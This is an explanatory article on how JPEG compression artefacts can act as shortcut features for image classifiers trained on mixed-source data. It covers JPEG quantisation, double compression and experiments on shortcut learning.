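# JPEG compression artefacts as a shortcut feature in image classifiers trained on mixed-source data

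## Shortcut features and images from mixed sources

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, learns from labelled examples to assign pictures to a fixed list of classes. Most of those examples are JPEG files. JPEG makes a photograph smaller by discarding fine detail. The person or software saving the file sets how much to discard with the quality factor, which usually runs from 1 to 100, with lower values giving stronger compression. This setting varies between websites, cameras and archives. If the differences happen to match the classes, a classifier can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the pictures show.

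Suppose a botanist builds a dataset of 100 plant species. The photographs of 50 species come from a photo-sharing site that compresses every upload heavily, and the rest come from a museum archive that hardly compresses at all. She trains a network, and it gets an excellent score on held-out photographs. Then a colleague re-saves all the held-out files at the same compression setting, and the score drops sharply, although the plants look much the same. The network had learned something about plants, but it had also learned to associate heavy compression with the first 50 species.

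Compression alone does little to identify a species here, since it only improves a blind guess from one in 100 to one in 50. It matters when the network has to choose between a species from the site and a lookalike from the archive, because compression is then enough to tell them apart. The botanist is invented, but her problem is realistic. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) compressed half the classes of a bird dataset, reasoning that such a pattern might arise when training data come from different sources.

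### Source, correlation, shortcut, confound

A *source* is any origin of a group of images that has its own way of processing files, such as a website, camera, hospital, archive or image generator. *Label-source correlation* is how well an image's source predicts its class. In the botanist's case, a table with a row for each species and a column for each source would show this correlation, because each row would have all its photographs in a single column. If she had taken half of each species' photographs from each source, the source would not help predict the species.

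Researchers put numbers on such tables in more than one way. In 2023 Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built an artificial dataset of city and country cars and stated the share of each class that appears on its usual background. They set it to 0.95, where 0.5 would mean no correlation. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible:

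$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of rows and columns in the table, and $\chi^2$ is the usual statistic for how far the table departs from independence. A share of 0.95 in a balanced two-class table corresponds to a V of 0.90. The botanist's table has a V of 1 even though the source only narrows the species down to 50, because V is symmetric and the species determines the source. Stojnić and colleagues measured V between JPEG settings and class labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and got 0.047 for the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet21k. They call these values low and hard to interpret, and rely only on the comparison between the two.

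A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. It helps on new images drawn from the same distribution as the training images, but fails on images that differ from them systematically. This definition follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which ties it to tests on both kinds of images.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature is *spurious*, and it can exist in a dataset without doing harm. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on that feature. The survey also separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Waterbirds do appear on water more often than landbirds, but if only the waterbird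 photographs in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, the collector has created that correlation. Correlations between compression and class mostly arise in sampling too, since a class such as ferns has no inherent link to how its images are compressed. Other camera settings can be harder to categorise. Stojnić and colleagues found that web images with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than images of plots of land, presumably because of where photographers stand.

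In causal statistics, a confounder, or *confound*, is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. Machine-learning papers often use the word for the shortcut feature itself, which *Navigating Shortcuts* advises against. The causal meaning fits mixed-source data, where the source is the confounder. It determines how the files were processed and, because the collector used different sources for different classes, which labels are likely. A *compression confound* is a label-source correlation that a classifier can exploit through compression traces, the measurable marks that JPEG leaves in the pixels.

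### Why training for accuracy brings in the source

An image can be written as a pair, $X=(S,N)$. The semantic part $S$ is what the task is about, such as leaves, petals and stem shape when the task is to identify plants. The nuisance part $N$ is whatever would differ if someone else had captured or processed the same scene, such as compression traces, resolution and sensor noise. The split depends on the task, so an investigator who wants to know which website a photograph came from would treat $N$ as the signal and the petals as nuisance. The split is also an idealisation, because strong compression damages $S$ as well as changing $N$.

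Training adjusts the network so that its errors on the labels become as small as possible. Nothing in that objective mentions $S$. The best available prediction uses everything in the image, and if $S$ and $N$ are independent within each class, their evidence simply multiplies. For two species A and B:

$$\frac{P(A\mid S,N)}{P(B\mid S,N)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid B)}\times\frac{P(N\mid A)}{P(N\mid B)}$$

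Suppose two plant species, A and B, are equally common in a dataset, and 90% of A's photographs and 10% of B's are heavily compressed. In one heavily compressed photograph, the leaves favour B by 3 to 1, but the compression favours A by 9 to 1, so together they favour A by 3 to 1. Three out of four such photographs in this dataset show A, so a network that ignored compression would make more mistakes on the dataset's images.

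If someone then re-saves every file at the heavy setting, compression no longer separates the species and the last factor should become 1, but the trained network still applies its factor of 9. It now recognises a photograph of B only if the leaves favour B by more than 9 to 1. If the two species had been equally compressed from the start, the last factor would have been 1 during training too, and $N$ would have dropped out.

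This argument has a limit. Under the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimise, the most a classifier can gain from $N$ is the conditional mutual information $I(Y;N\mid S)$, the information that $N$ carries about the label $Y$ beyond what $S$ supplies. When the plant is unmistakable, that quantity is zero, so a perfect learner would gain nothing from compression. Real models can still end up with shortcuts when the relevant features would suffice, and *Navigating Shortcuts* gives two reasons: training tends to find whichever feature is easier to learn, and it favours a spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. Both reasons could apply to compression, since a website may apply one setting to thousands of files, while photographs of ferns vary.

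Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits and two kinds of medical image, varying how strongly a second attribute correlated with the label in the training data. The strength of this correlation also affected how much the models relied on the attribute as a shortcut.

### Three ways for compression to change a result

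The botanist's colleague saw accuracy fall after re-saving the files. That alone does not establish a shortcut, because compression can lower accuracy in other ways.

Compression can destroy detail that the task needs. *Deep Learning-based Compression Detection for explainable Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that this loss makes faces harder to recognise, and that the error rates of several face recognition systems fell significantly when the researchers discarded images with severe artefacts. In the notation above, the loss is in $S$, so retraining cannot restore the missing detail.

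A network trained without JPEG artefacts may also perform worse on compressed images because the artefacts are unfamiliar, even when all the useful detail survives. *Detecting and Segmenting Adversarial Graphics Patterns from Images* (2021) reports, for example, that models trained without JPEG compression did much worse on compressed test images even at quality 90, a mild setting. The researchers' remedy was to compress training images too. Earlier work on JPEG and neural networks, which *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) reviews, mostly recorded how performance changes as test images are compressed at various settings. This work includes ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately corrupted ImageNet pictures. Such measurements show how much accuracy a model loses, but they do not separate the effect of lost detail from that of unfamiliarity.

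Finally, compression can predict the label, and it is a shortcut only when it does. A classifier that relies on it can fail even if the images keep their detail and the artefacts are familiar from training, because the link between artefacts and classes has changed.

Lost detail and unfamiliar artefacts normally lower accuracy, whereas a shortcut raises it for as long as the correlation holds and lowers it afterwards. The most useful way to tell them apart is therefore to look for a gain in accuracy. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They used frozen encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn images into vectors and receive no further training, and labelled each test image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in a reference set. In the first arrangement, all the reference images shared one processing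 setting and the test image had another, which is the ordinary test for unfamiliar processing. In the second, only reference images of the correct class shared the test image's setting. In the third, only those of the wrong classes did. Processing helped or hurt the predictions depending on which classes shared the test image's setting. Damage to the test image cannot explain this, because the same test image can appear in both of the last two arrangements.

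Stojnić and colleagues then showed the same pattern in networks they trained themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings, and recompressed each training image with either its class's setting or a random one. As they raised the probability of using the class's own setting, accuracy rose on test images recompressed by the same rule but fell on the original test images. The fall was not noticeable at weak correlations and grew as they became stronger, so the small values of V in ImageNet do not imply that every ImageNet classifier is badly compromised. The risk is greater when a dataset combines two or three sources and takes whole classes from each.

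### From a source tag to compression

"Clever Hans" has become a name for any system that gets the right answers from the wrong cue. The original Clever Hans was a horse that, around 1900, seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the faces of the people who questioned him. Geirhos and colleagues list other names under which machine learning researchers had already studied the problem, including dataset bias and covariate shift.

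The best-known case in image classification also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patches of an image statistically. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. The researchers then computed heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to a decision. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a small copyright tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source.

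About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the benchmark's makers had collected the images automatically from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and that the horse pictures very often came with a watermark. This is an almost pure case of label-source correlation, and nobody noticed it for nearly a decade.

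The deep network in that study did not use the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to its earlier training on more varied pictures. But it used another shortcut, which was closer to compression artefacts because it came from file preparation and had no counterpart in the scene. The researchers had made the images square by repeating the border pixels, and the network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, whose images mostly had plain blue sky at the borders. Changing the padding method strongly changed the network's predictions.

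A year later, Geirhos and colleagues gave the field a common vocabulary and explained why ordinary testing misses such cases. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, so a rule about position works as well as a rule about shape. The position rule also works on any test set made in the same way. Researchers usually split one pool of images at random into training and test sets, which preserves every correlation in the pool, including those with the source. The botanist's excellent first score came from such a split. More data does not necessarily help, since large collections have systematic biases too.

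Later and larger networks still use source marks as shortcuts. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that many of ImageNet's training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation images, overall accuracy fell for every model they tested, by an average of 10.7 percentage points, while accuracy on cartons rose. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

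Yet anyone who looked through enough of the horse or carton images could have seen those marks, and the same is true of a telltale background such as grass behind cows. Compression artefacts are harder to notice. Hoffmann and colleagues describe them as usually barely perceptible to people, and because they cover the whole picture, they cannot be cropped out. The file format does not reveal them either when every file is a JPEG, because the clue is only how strongly each one is compressed. Removing a tag gives a clean picture for comparison, but the detail that JPEG discards cannot be recovered without the original file.

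Image encoders can retain information about JPEG compression without being trained to recognise it. Ramos and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of frozen encoders to identify which of six JPEG settings had been applied to an ImageNet picture. Accuracy exceeded 80% with some encoders trained to match images to captions, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

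## How JPEG compression marks an image

Those networks received only pixels, so the JPEG settings must have left marks in the pixels. Most of these marks come from one step, in which the software rounds numbers coarsely to save space. One mark comes from an earlier step that lowers the colour resolution.

The JPEG algorithm comes from *Information technology* (1992), a standard of the International Telecommunication Union, which still lists it as in force. Many programs run the algorithm using libjpeg, a free software library first released in 1991.

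### Colour, blocks and cosines

A digital photograph usually has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, from 0 to 255. The JPEG encoder, the program that writes the file, first converts these into one brightness channel, $Y$, and two colour channels, $C_b$ and $C_r$. Ecma International's *JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF)* (2009), which documents a widely used file format for JPEG images, gives these formulas:

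$$\begin{aligned}Y&=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B\\C_b&=-0.1687R-0.3313G+0.5B+128\\C_r&=0.5R-0.4187G-0.0813B+128\end{aligned}$$

A grey pixel has equal red, green and blue values, so both of its colour channels come out at 128.

People see differences in brightness more sharply than differences in colour, so encoders usually store the colour channels at a lower resolution, which is called *chroma subsampling*. In its most common form, 4:2:0, each square of 2×2 pixels keeps its four $Y$ values but has only one $C_b$ and one $C_r$ value, so it needs six numbers instead of twelve.

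Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, starting at the top left corner, and processes every block separately. With 4:2:0 subsampling, a block in a colour channel covers 16×16 pixels of the picture. The encoder subtracts 128 from each value, so that mid-grey becomes zero, and applies the *discrete cosine transform* (DCT):

$$S_{vu}=\frac{1}{4}\,C_u C_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

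Here $s_{yx}$ is the value in row $y$ and column $x$ of the block. The factors $C_u$ and $C_v$ equal $1/\sqrt{2}$ when their index is 0, and 1 otherwise. Each of the 64 coefficients gives the strength of one wave pattern in the block, where $u$ sets how rapidly the pattern alternates from left to right and $v$ does the same from top to bottom. $S_{00}$ is the coefficient of the constant pattern and equals eight times the block's average. $S_{77}$ is the coefficient of the finest pattern, which is close to a chequerboard of single pixels. The DCT itself loses no information, because an inverse formula recovers the original values from the coefficients.

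### Rounding by the quantisation table

The main loss comes next. The quantisation table contains a step size $Q_{vu}$ for each coefficient. The encoder divides the coefficient by its step and rounds to the nearest whole number, $k_{vu}$. The decoder, the program that opens the file, later multiplies by the same step to get a restored coefficient, $R_{vu}$:

$$k_{vu}=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{S_{vu}}{Q_{vu}}\right),\qquad R_{vu}=k_{vu}\,Q_{vu}$$

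A restored coefficient is therefore always a multiple of its step. An annex to the standard contains this table for the brightness channel:

| | $u=0$ | $u=1$ | $u=2$ | $u=3$ | $u=4$ | $u=5$ | $u=6$ | $u=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v=0$ | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| $v=1$ | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| $v=2$ | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| $v=3$ | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
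| $v=4$ | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| $v=5$ | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| $v=6$ | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| $v=7$ | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The top left entry applies to $S_{00}$ and the bottom right entry to $S_{77}$. According to ITU, the numbers are based on measurements of what viewers can perceive and are only examples, so encoders may use others. A second table, for the colour channels, contains mostly 99s.

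The quality factor scales these tables. Lane (1998), in *jcparam.c*, a source file of libjpeg, lists the same 64 numbers for brightness and converts a quality factor $q$ into a percentage $F$, which then multiplies every entry $T_{vu}$ of the standard table:

$$F=\begin{cases}\lfloor 5000/q\rfloor & \text{if } q<50\\ 200-2q & \text{if } q\ge 50\end{cases}\qquad\quad Q_{vu}=\left\lfloor\frac{F\,T_{vu}+50}{100}\right\rfloor$$

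The half brackets mean rounding down. The code also keeps each step at 1 or above and, for ordinary files, at 255 or below. At quality 50, $F$ is 100 and the table is unchanged, which is why *JPEG quality estimation using simple least squares matching of quantization tables* (2024) gives it as the table for that setting. At quality 75, the default in libjpeg, the steps are about half as large. ITU notes that halving the steps usually makes the compressed image nearly indistinguishable from the original.

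At quality 20, $F$ is 250 and the entry 16 becomes a step of 40. At quality 96, $F$ is 8 and the same entry becomes a step of 1. At quality 20, the decoder restores a coefficient of 23 as 40, because 23/40 is 0.575, which rounds to 1. At quality 96, it restores the coefficient as 23. The entry 99, for the finest pattern, becomes a step of 248 at quality 20 and 8 at quality 96. That pattern's coefficient therefore rounds to zero if its size is below 124 at quality 20, or below 4 at quality 96.

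After rounding, the encoder packs the numbers without further loss. It reads each block in a zigzag from the coarse patterns to the fine ones, which groups the many zeros together. It then gives short codes to the values that occur often. The encoder stores the quantisation table in the file's header because the decoder needs it.

To open the file, the decoder unpacks the quantised coefficients, multiplies each by its quantisation step, applies the inverse DCT and adds 128. It sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255, enlarges the colour channels to full size, and converts the result to red, green and blue values rounded to whole numbers.

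### The marks that remain in the pixels

**Block edges.** Because the encoder rounds each block separately, it can increase the difference in brightness between neighbouring blocks. Suppose two adjacent blocks of sky differ by half a grey level on average, with $S_{00}$ at 19 in one and 23 in the other. At quality 20, the decoder restores these values as 0 and 40. Since $S_{00}$ is eight times the block's average, the blocks now differ by 5 grey levels. A faint edge appears along their border, and all such edges lie on a grid with lines eight pixels apart.

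Fan and de Queiroz (2003), in *Identification of Bitmap Compression History*, used this grid to test whether an image had ever been a JPEG. They compared the distribution of differences between neighbouring pixels inside blocks with the distribution of differences across block borders. The two should be alike in an uncompressed image. With a fixed threshold, the method detected most compressed images at quality factors up to 90, where the compression may not be noticeable to viewers.

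**Missing high frequencies and ringing.** Sharp edges show two more marks. In a block where a dark area meets a bright one, every row might be 78, 78, 78, 78, 178, 178, 178, 178. The only nonzero coefficients are then $S_{01}$, $S_{03}$, $S_{05}$ and $S_{07}$, at about −362, 127, −85 and 72. At quality 20, their steps are 28, 40, 100 and 153, so the decoder restores them as −364, 120, −100 and 0. Every row becomes 73, 88, 68, 89, 167, 188, 168, 183.

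Rounding has removed the finest of the four patterns. Across a whole photograph, such losses remove fine texture, because fine patterns tend to be weak and are rounded in the largest steps. The two flat areas also now have ripples, called *ringing*. The patterns originally added up to a flat surface on each side of the edge, but rounding changed their strengths, so they no longer do. The ripples can spread through the block but not into the next one. At quality 96, decompression restores the same row to within one grey level.

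**Gaps in the coefficient histogram.** This mark is invisible to the eye but easy to measure. A greyscale picture of 512×512 pixels has 4,096 blocks, and so 4,096 values of $S_{00}$. In an uncompressed picture, the histogram of these values is fairly smooth. After compression at quality 20, the values are all multiples of the quantisation step, which is 40, so the histogram has bars only at 0, 40, 80 and so on.

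Coefficients recomputed from the decoded pixels partly fill the gaps, because the decoder has rounded those pixels to whole numbers. Fan and de Queiroz calculated that this rounding adds an error with a variance of 1/12, or a standard deviation of about 0.29, to each coefficient. The bars widen into narrow bumps, which stay separate when the step is large and merge as it approaches 1. Cutting off pixel values at 0 and 255 can cause larger errors, so they excluded blocks where this might have happened.

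They then tried to recover the quantisation tables of seven greyscale images from the pixels alone. They made no errors when they assumed that the table was a scaled version of the standard one. Without that assumption, they could not determine many steps at low quality, because nearly all the relevant coefficients had been rounded to zero. The estimates also became less reliable above quality 95, where the bumps merge.

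Chroma subsampling causes **colour bleeding**, the spread of colour across object boundaries. For example, the boundary between a red petal and a grey stone might run through the middle of a 2×2 square, with two red pixels at (220, 40, 40) and two almost equally bright grey ones at (94, 94, 94). The encoder averages their colour values, and a decoder that repeats the average turns all four pixels dull red, (157, 67, 67). The boundary disappears within this square before any coefficients are rounded. Many decoders instead blend each colour value with its neighbours, which smooths the transition but still spreads the colour. Coarse rounding of the colour channels' coefficients then adds block edges 16 pixels apart.

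### Why quality numbers are not comparable

A quality factor specifies the compression only if the software that used it is also known. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* points out that the number is not part of the JPEG standard and is not stored in the file. The file stores the quantisation table, so a program that reports the "quality" of an existing file has to infer it from that table, for instance by finding the closest scaled version of the standard table.

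Different software starts from different tables. *zenjpeg 0.8.1*, another JPEG library, includes an alternative table that begins with 16, like the standard one, but ends with 418 instead of 99. The library scales its tables by libjpeg's rule, so at quality 96 the step for the finest pattern is 33 with this table and 8 with the standard one. The step for $S_{00}$ is 1 with both. According to *Know Your Library* (Beneš, Hofer and Böhme, 2022), Adobe's programs and ImageMagick, a common image-processing tool, use their own quality scales. Their tables differ recognisably from the standard ones. Kornblum (2008) explains how investigators can use such differences to identify images that software has processed.

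Different versions of the same library can compress an image differently. Beneš and colleagues compared all versions of libjpeg since 1998, and one version of a faster offshoot, on 1,000 colour and 1,000 greyscale images. With default settings, the versions fell into three groups that compressed colour images differently. Between any two groups, more than 99% of the colour images differed in at least one coefficient, while the greyscale images were identical.

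Differences between library versions are small compared with the effect of changing the quality factor. Between the two most similar groups of versions, about 0.1% of the coefficients differed in the median image. Changing the quality from 75 to 90 within one version changed about 23%. Files that a website and an archive both label "quality 90" may therefore differ slightly because of library versions, or substantially because of different tables or chroma subsampling.

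### Compressing twice

Photographs from the web have often been JPEG-compressed more than once. A camera saves the first JPEG, and a website may compress it again on upload. The second compression rounds coefficients that are already multiples of the first compression's quantization step, and the result can differ from what a single compression would give.

Suppose a camera saves a photograph at quality 85 and a website saves it again at quality 90, both with libjpeg's rule and the same block grid. For the table entry 16, the first step is 5 and the second is 3. Leaving aside the small errors from rounding pixels, the coefficients change as follows:

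| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first compression | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| After the second compression | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 30 |

A single compression with a step of 3 can produce coefficients of 3, 12, 18 and 27. These values are missing if the image was first compressed with a step of 5, and the gaps repeat every 15 units. For example, an original coefficient of 13 becomes 12 after one compression with a step of 3, but if a step of 5 comes first, it becomes 15 and the second compression leaves it unchanged.

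Reversing the order, with a step of 3 followed by a step of 5, leaves a different pattern. The first compression produces multiples of 3, which the second rounds to the nearest multiple of 5. Both 3 and 6 become 5, and both 9 and 12 become 10, but only 15 becomes 15. Every multiple of 5 can occur, so the histogram has no gaps beyond those of ordinary compression, but two bars that are too tall are always followed by one that is too short.

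The header records only the last compression. A file with the quantisation table for quality 90 may therefore contain traces of an earlier compression at quality 20, and images from two sources can have identical headers but different compression traces in their pixels.

The order also determines whether a later compression can hide an earlier one. At quality 20, the coefficient of 23 became 40. Re-saving the image at quality 96, where the step is 1, leaves it at 40, so the mild compression preserves the traces of the strong one. If the image is saved at quality 96 first, the coefficient stays at 23 and then becomes 40 at quality 20, as it would have without the first compression. In the botanist's dataset, re-saving all the files at a mild setting would have left the website's photographs recognisable.

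### When the block grid shifts

This arithmetic holds only if the second compression uses the same blocks as the first, and cropping usually shifts them. If someone removes three columns of pixels from the left of a JPEG image and saves it again, the new blocks begin three pixels further into the old grid. Each new block then contains parts of two old ones, or of four if the crop also shifts the rows, and the old block edges run through its interior. Its coefficients mix those of the old blocks and no longer fall on multiples of the old steps.

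The old grid can sit in 64 positions relative to the new one, and only one is aligned, so a random crop has a 63 in 64 chance of misaligning the two grids. The earlier compression may still be detectable. Fan and de Queiroz find the old grid by looking for the position where the differences between neighbouring pixels are largest, and an investigator can then compute the coefficients on that grid. This works only if the second compression was too weak to cover the traces of the first.

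Alignment with the grid also affects neural networks, at least for some tasks. In *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression*, Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues (2020) compressed images at quality 100, where all the steps are 1, and cut patches from them either in line with the grid or at random positions. They trained four convolutional networks to identify which of 28 camera models took a photograph. Accuracy was at most 0.71 when networks trained only on aligned patches were tested on randomly placed ones, and above 0.88 for every other combination of training and test patches. Part of what the networks had learned evidently depended on the position of the grid.

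When Mandelli and colleagues trained the same four designs to recognise objects and scenes, alignment made no systematic difference. They suggest that these networks rely on visual content that a shift does not disturb. But the researchers had not linked grid positions to classes, so the networks had little to gain from using the grid. An object classifier might still use it in a dataset where one source crops its images and another does not.

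### Cropping, shrinking and saving as PNG

An image normally changes again between the website and the classifier. Someone may crop it, a program shrinks it to the size the network accepts, and many datasets store their images as PNG, which preserves every pixel value. The following table gives the usual effect of each operation on the marks, inferred from how JPEG compression produces them.

| Mark | Cropping | Shrinking | Saving as PNG |
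|---|---|---|---|
| Block edges | Remain, usually in a new position | Move closer together and blur, or disappear | Remain |
| Ringing | Remains | Weakens | Remains |
| Missing high frequencies | Remain missing | Become hard to tell from the effect of shrinking | Remain missing |
| Gaps in the histogram | Remain on the old grid | Mostly disappear | Remain, with slight blurring |
| Colour bleeding | Remains | Weakens | Remains |

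How much evidence of JPEG compression survives shrinking depends on the photograph's original size. Many ImageNet classifiers take 224×224-pixel images. If a photograph's shorter side shrinks from 375 pixels to 224, the block edges, originally 8 pixels apart, end up about 4.8 pixels apart and may still form a regular pattern. If it shrinks from 3,000 pixels, they end up 0.6 pixels apart. No image can show a pattern that repeats more often than every two pixels, so the grid is lost, except for faint interference patterns if the image is shrunk without enough smoothing. Missing fine detail is no longer a clue either, because shrinking removes the same detail from uncompressed photographs.

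Errors in the coarse patterns last longer than errors in the fine ones as an image is shrunk. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which reduces errors inside a block but leaves the error in the block's average brightness until whole blocks merge. At quality 20, rounding $S_{00}$ can make that average wrong by up to 2.5 grey levels, compared with about 0.06 at quality 96. A gentle gradient in a smooth area such as the sky may therefore still show small steps in brightness after the grid has become too fine to see.

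Experiments confirm that some effect of compression survives preprocessing. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* compressed the test images before each network's own preprocessing, such as cropping to 224×224 pixels. Heavy to moderate compression still lowered accuracy considerably, though the drop does not show which compression marks survived.

The researchers compressed the images before the preparation steps because compressing them afterwards would have caused an unrealistically large loss of quality. If an image is shrunk before compression, each 8×8 block covers more of the scene, and no later resizing weakens the block grid before it reaches the network. Experiments that compress images at the network's input size may therefore exaggerate how easily a classifier can detect compression in large photographs from the web.

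Converting a JPEG to PNG removes the header with its quantisation table but keeps the pixels that the JPEG decoder produced, including all their compression marks. Fan and de Queiroz designed their method for this situation, in which a program receives pixels without any record of their history. The conversion can also add a slight mark. When Beneš and colleagues opened the same colour JPEG files with different versions of libjpeg, the pixels often differed, usually by too little to see. Two archives that convert identical files to PNG may therefore end up with slightly different images. Sorting a dataset by file type would count a PNG as uncompressed even if it had previously been a JPEG of quality 20.

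## How a classifier comes to rely on compression traces

Whether a classifier uses the compression traces it can detect depends on how well they predict the labels in the training data and how easily the network can extract them compared with features of the object in the picture.

### A worked example with two species

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of photographs of two plant species, A and B. As in the earlier example, 90% of A's photographs and 10% of B's are heavily compressed, so guessing the species from the compression is correct for 90% of the images. Leaf appearance is slightly less reliable, indicating the right species in 85% of the photographs and the wrong one in the rest. Assume also that the two cues are independent within each species.

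Independent evidence adds up when it is written as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a heavily compressed photograph and $-1$ for any other, and let $l$ be $+1$ if the leaves look like A's and $-1$ if they look like B's. The best possible classifier for this dataset then computes

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid t,l)}{P(B\mid t,l)}=t\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}+l\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 2.20\,t+1.73\,l$$

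and answers A if the result is positive. Compression has the larger weight, so it wins whenever the cues disagree:

| Compression points to | Leaves point to | Share of images | Log-odds for the right species | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right species | Right species | 76.5% | 3.93 | Right |
| Right species | Wrong species | 13.5% | 0.46 | Right |
| Wrong species | Right species | 8.5% | −0.46 | Wrong |
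| Wrong species | Wrong species | 1.5% | −3.93 | Wrong |

The classifier is right for 90% of the images, the same as if it ignored the leaves. If someone re-saves every photograph at the heavy setting, $t$ is always $+1$. The log-odds are then 3.93 when the leaves look like A's and 0.46 when they look like B's. Both are positive, so the classifier always answers A and is right half the time. A classifier that used only the leaves would score 85% both before and after the re-saving.

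The classifier still responds to the leaves, which raise its estimated probability of A from 61% to 98%. Raising the threshold for answering A from 0 to 2.20 would therefore restore the 85% accuracy, but only because every file now has the same setting. Re-saving each photograph at a randomly chosen setting also lowers accuracy to 50%, but no single threshold can correct that.

The outcome depends sharply on which cue is stronger. If compression had agreed with the species in 80% of the training images, its weight would have been 1.39, and the classifier would have followed the leaves whenever the two cues disagreed. Its accuracy would then have been 85% throughout. The transition is more gradual with real photographs, because some show the plant clearly and others hardly at all, and compression matters most for the unclear ones.

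### Why compression is easy to learn

The example describes an ideal classifier with the reliability of both cues built in. A real network has to learn the cues during training, where compression has several advantages as a cue.

Recognising a leaf means combining edges into a shape that can appear at any position, size and angle. Detecting compression takes much less computation. A block edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels, and missing detail makes such differences smaller. A convolutional network can measure both effects with a small filter, which computes a weighted sum of a few neighbouring pixels and applies the same weights across the whole picture.

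Compression also affects the whole picture, whereas a plant may show only one clear leaf. An image of 224×224 pixels contains 784 JPEG blocks if it hasn't been resized since compression. If each block allowed a correct guess about the compression only 55% of the time, and the blocks were independent, a majority vote over all 784 would be right about 99.7% of the time. Real blocks are not independent, and a block of sky shows different marks from a block of foliage, but a network can still combine many weak clues.

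Stojnić and colleagues found that the early layers of a network already contain information about an image's compression. They divided ResNet50 into five successive groups of layers and trained a linear classifier on the output of each group to identify the JPEG setting. Accuracy was already high after the second group and improved after the third. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, accuracy then fell in the deeper layers, where the network forms its more abstract features. In a network trained on data with a strong link between JPEG settings and classes, where compression helped predict the class, accuracy kept rising through the final layers.

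An easily learned cue can also reduce the benefit of learning a harder one. In the two-species example, a classifier that guesses at random has a logarithmic loss of 0.69. Using the leaves alone would lower this to 0.42, a gain of 0.27. If the network learns about compression first, its loss falls to 0.33. Adding the leaves then lowers it only to 0.22, a gain of 0.10, and doesn't raise accuracy on the training data.

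A network may rely on compression even when the object is the better guide. According to Stojnić and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks rely on a simple spurious feature rather than a more informative one if the informative one is harder to learn, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. In the two-species example, a compression cue that is 80% reliable could therefore still do harm, although an ideal classifier would go by the leaves when the two conflict.

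### Frequency shortcuts

JPEG rounds the strengths of the wave patterns that make up an image, so compressing one class more than another gives the classes different mixes of frequencies. Earlier research had found that networks trained to predict continuous values learn low frequencies, the coarse patterns, first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues studied how networks use frequency differences between classes and asked whether classifiers also learn low frequencies first.

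The experiment used four artificial datasets of 32×32-pixel images, with frequencies divided into four bands from coarse to fine. Each dataset had four classes. One class contained frequencies from a single band, which differed between datasets. Two classes contained frequencies from the other three bands, and one of these classes also contained a fixed pattern of eight frequencies. The last class contained frequencies from all four bands.

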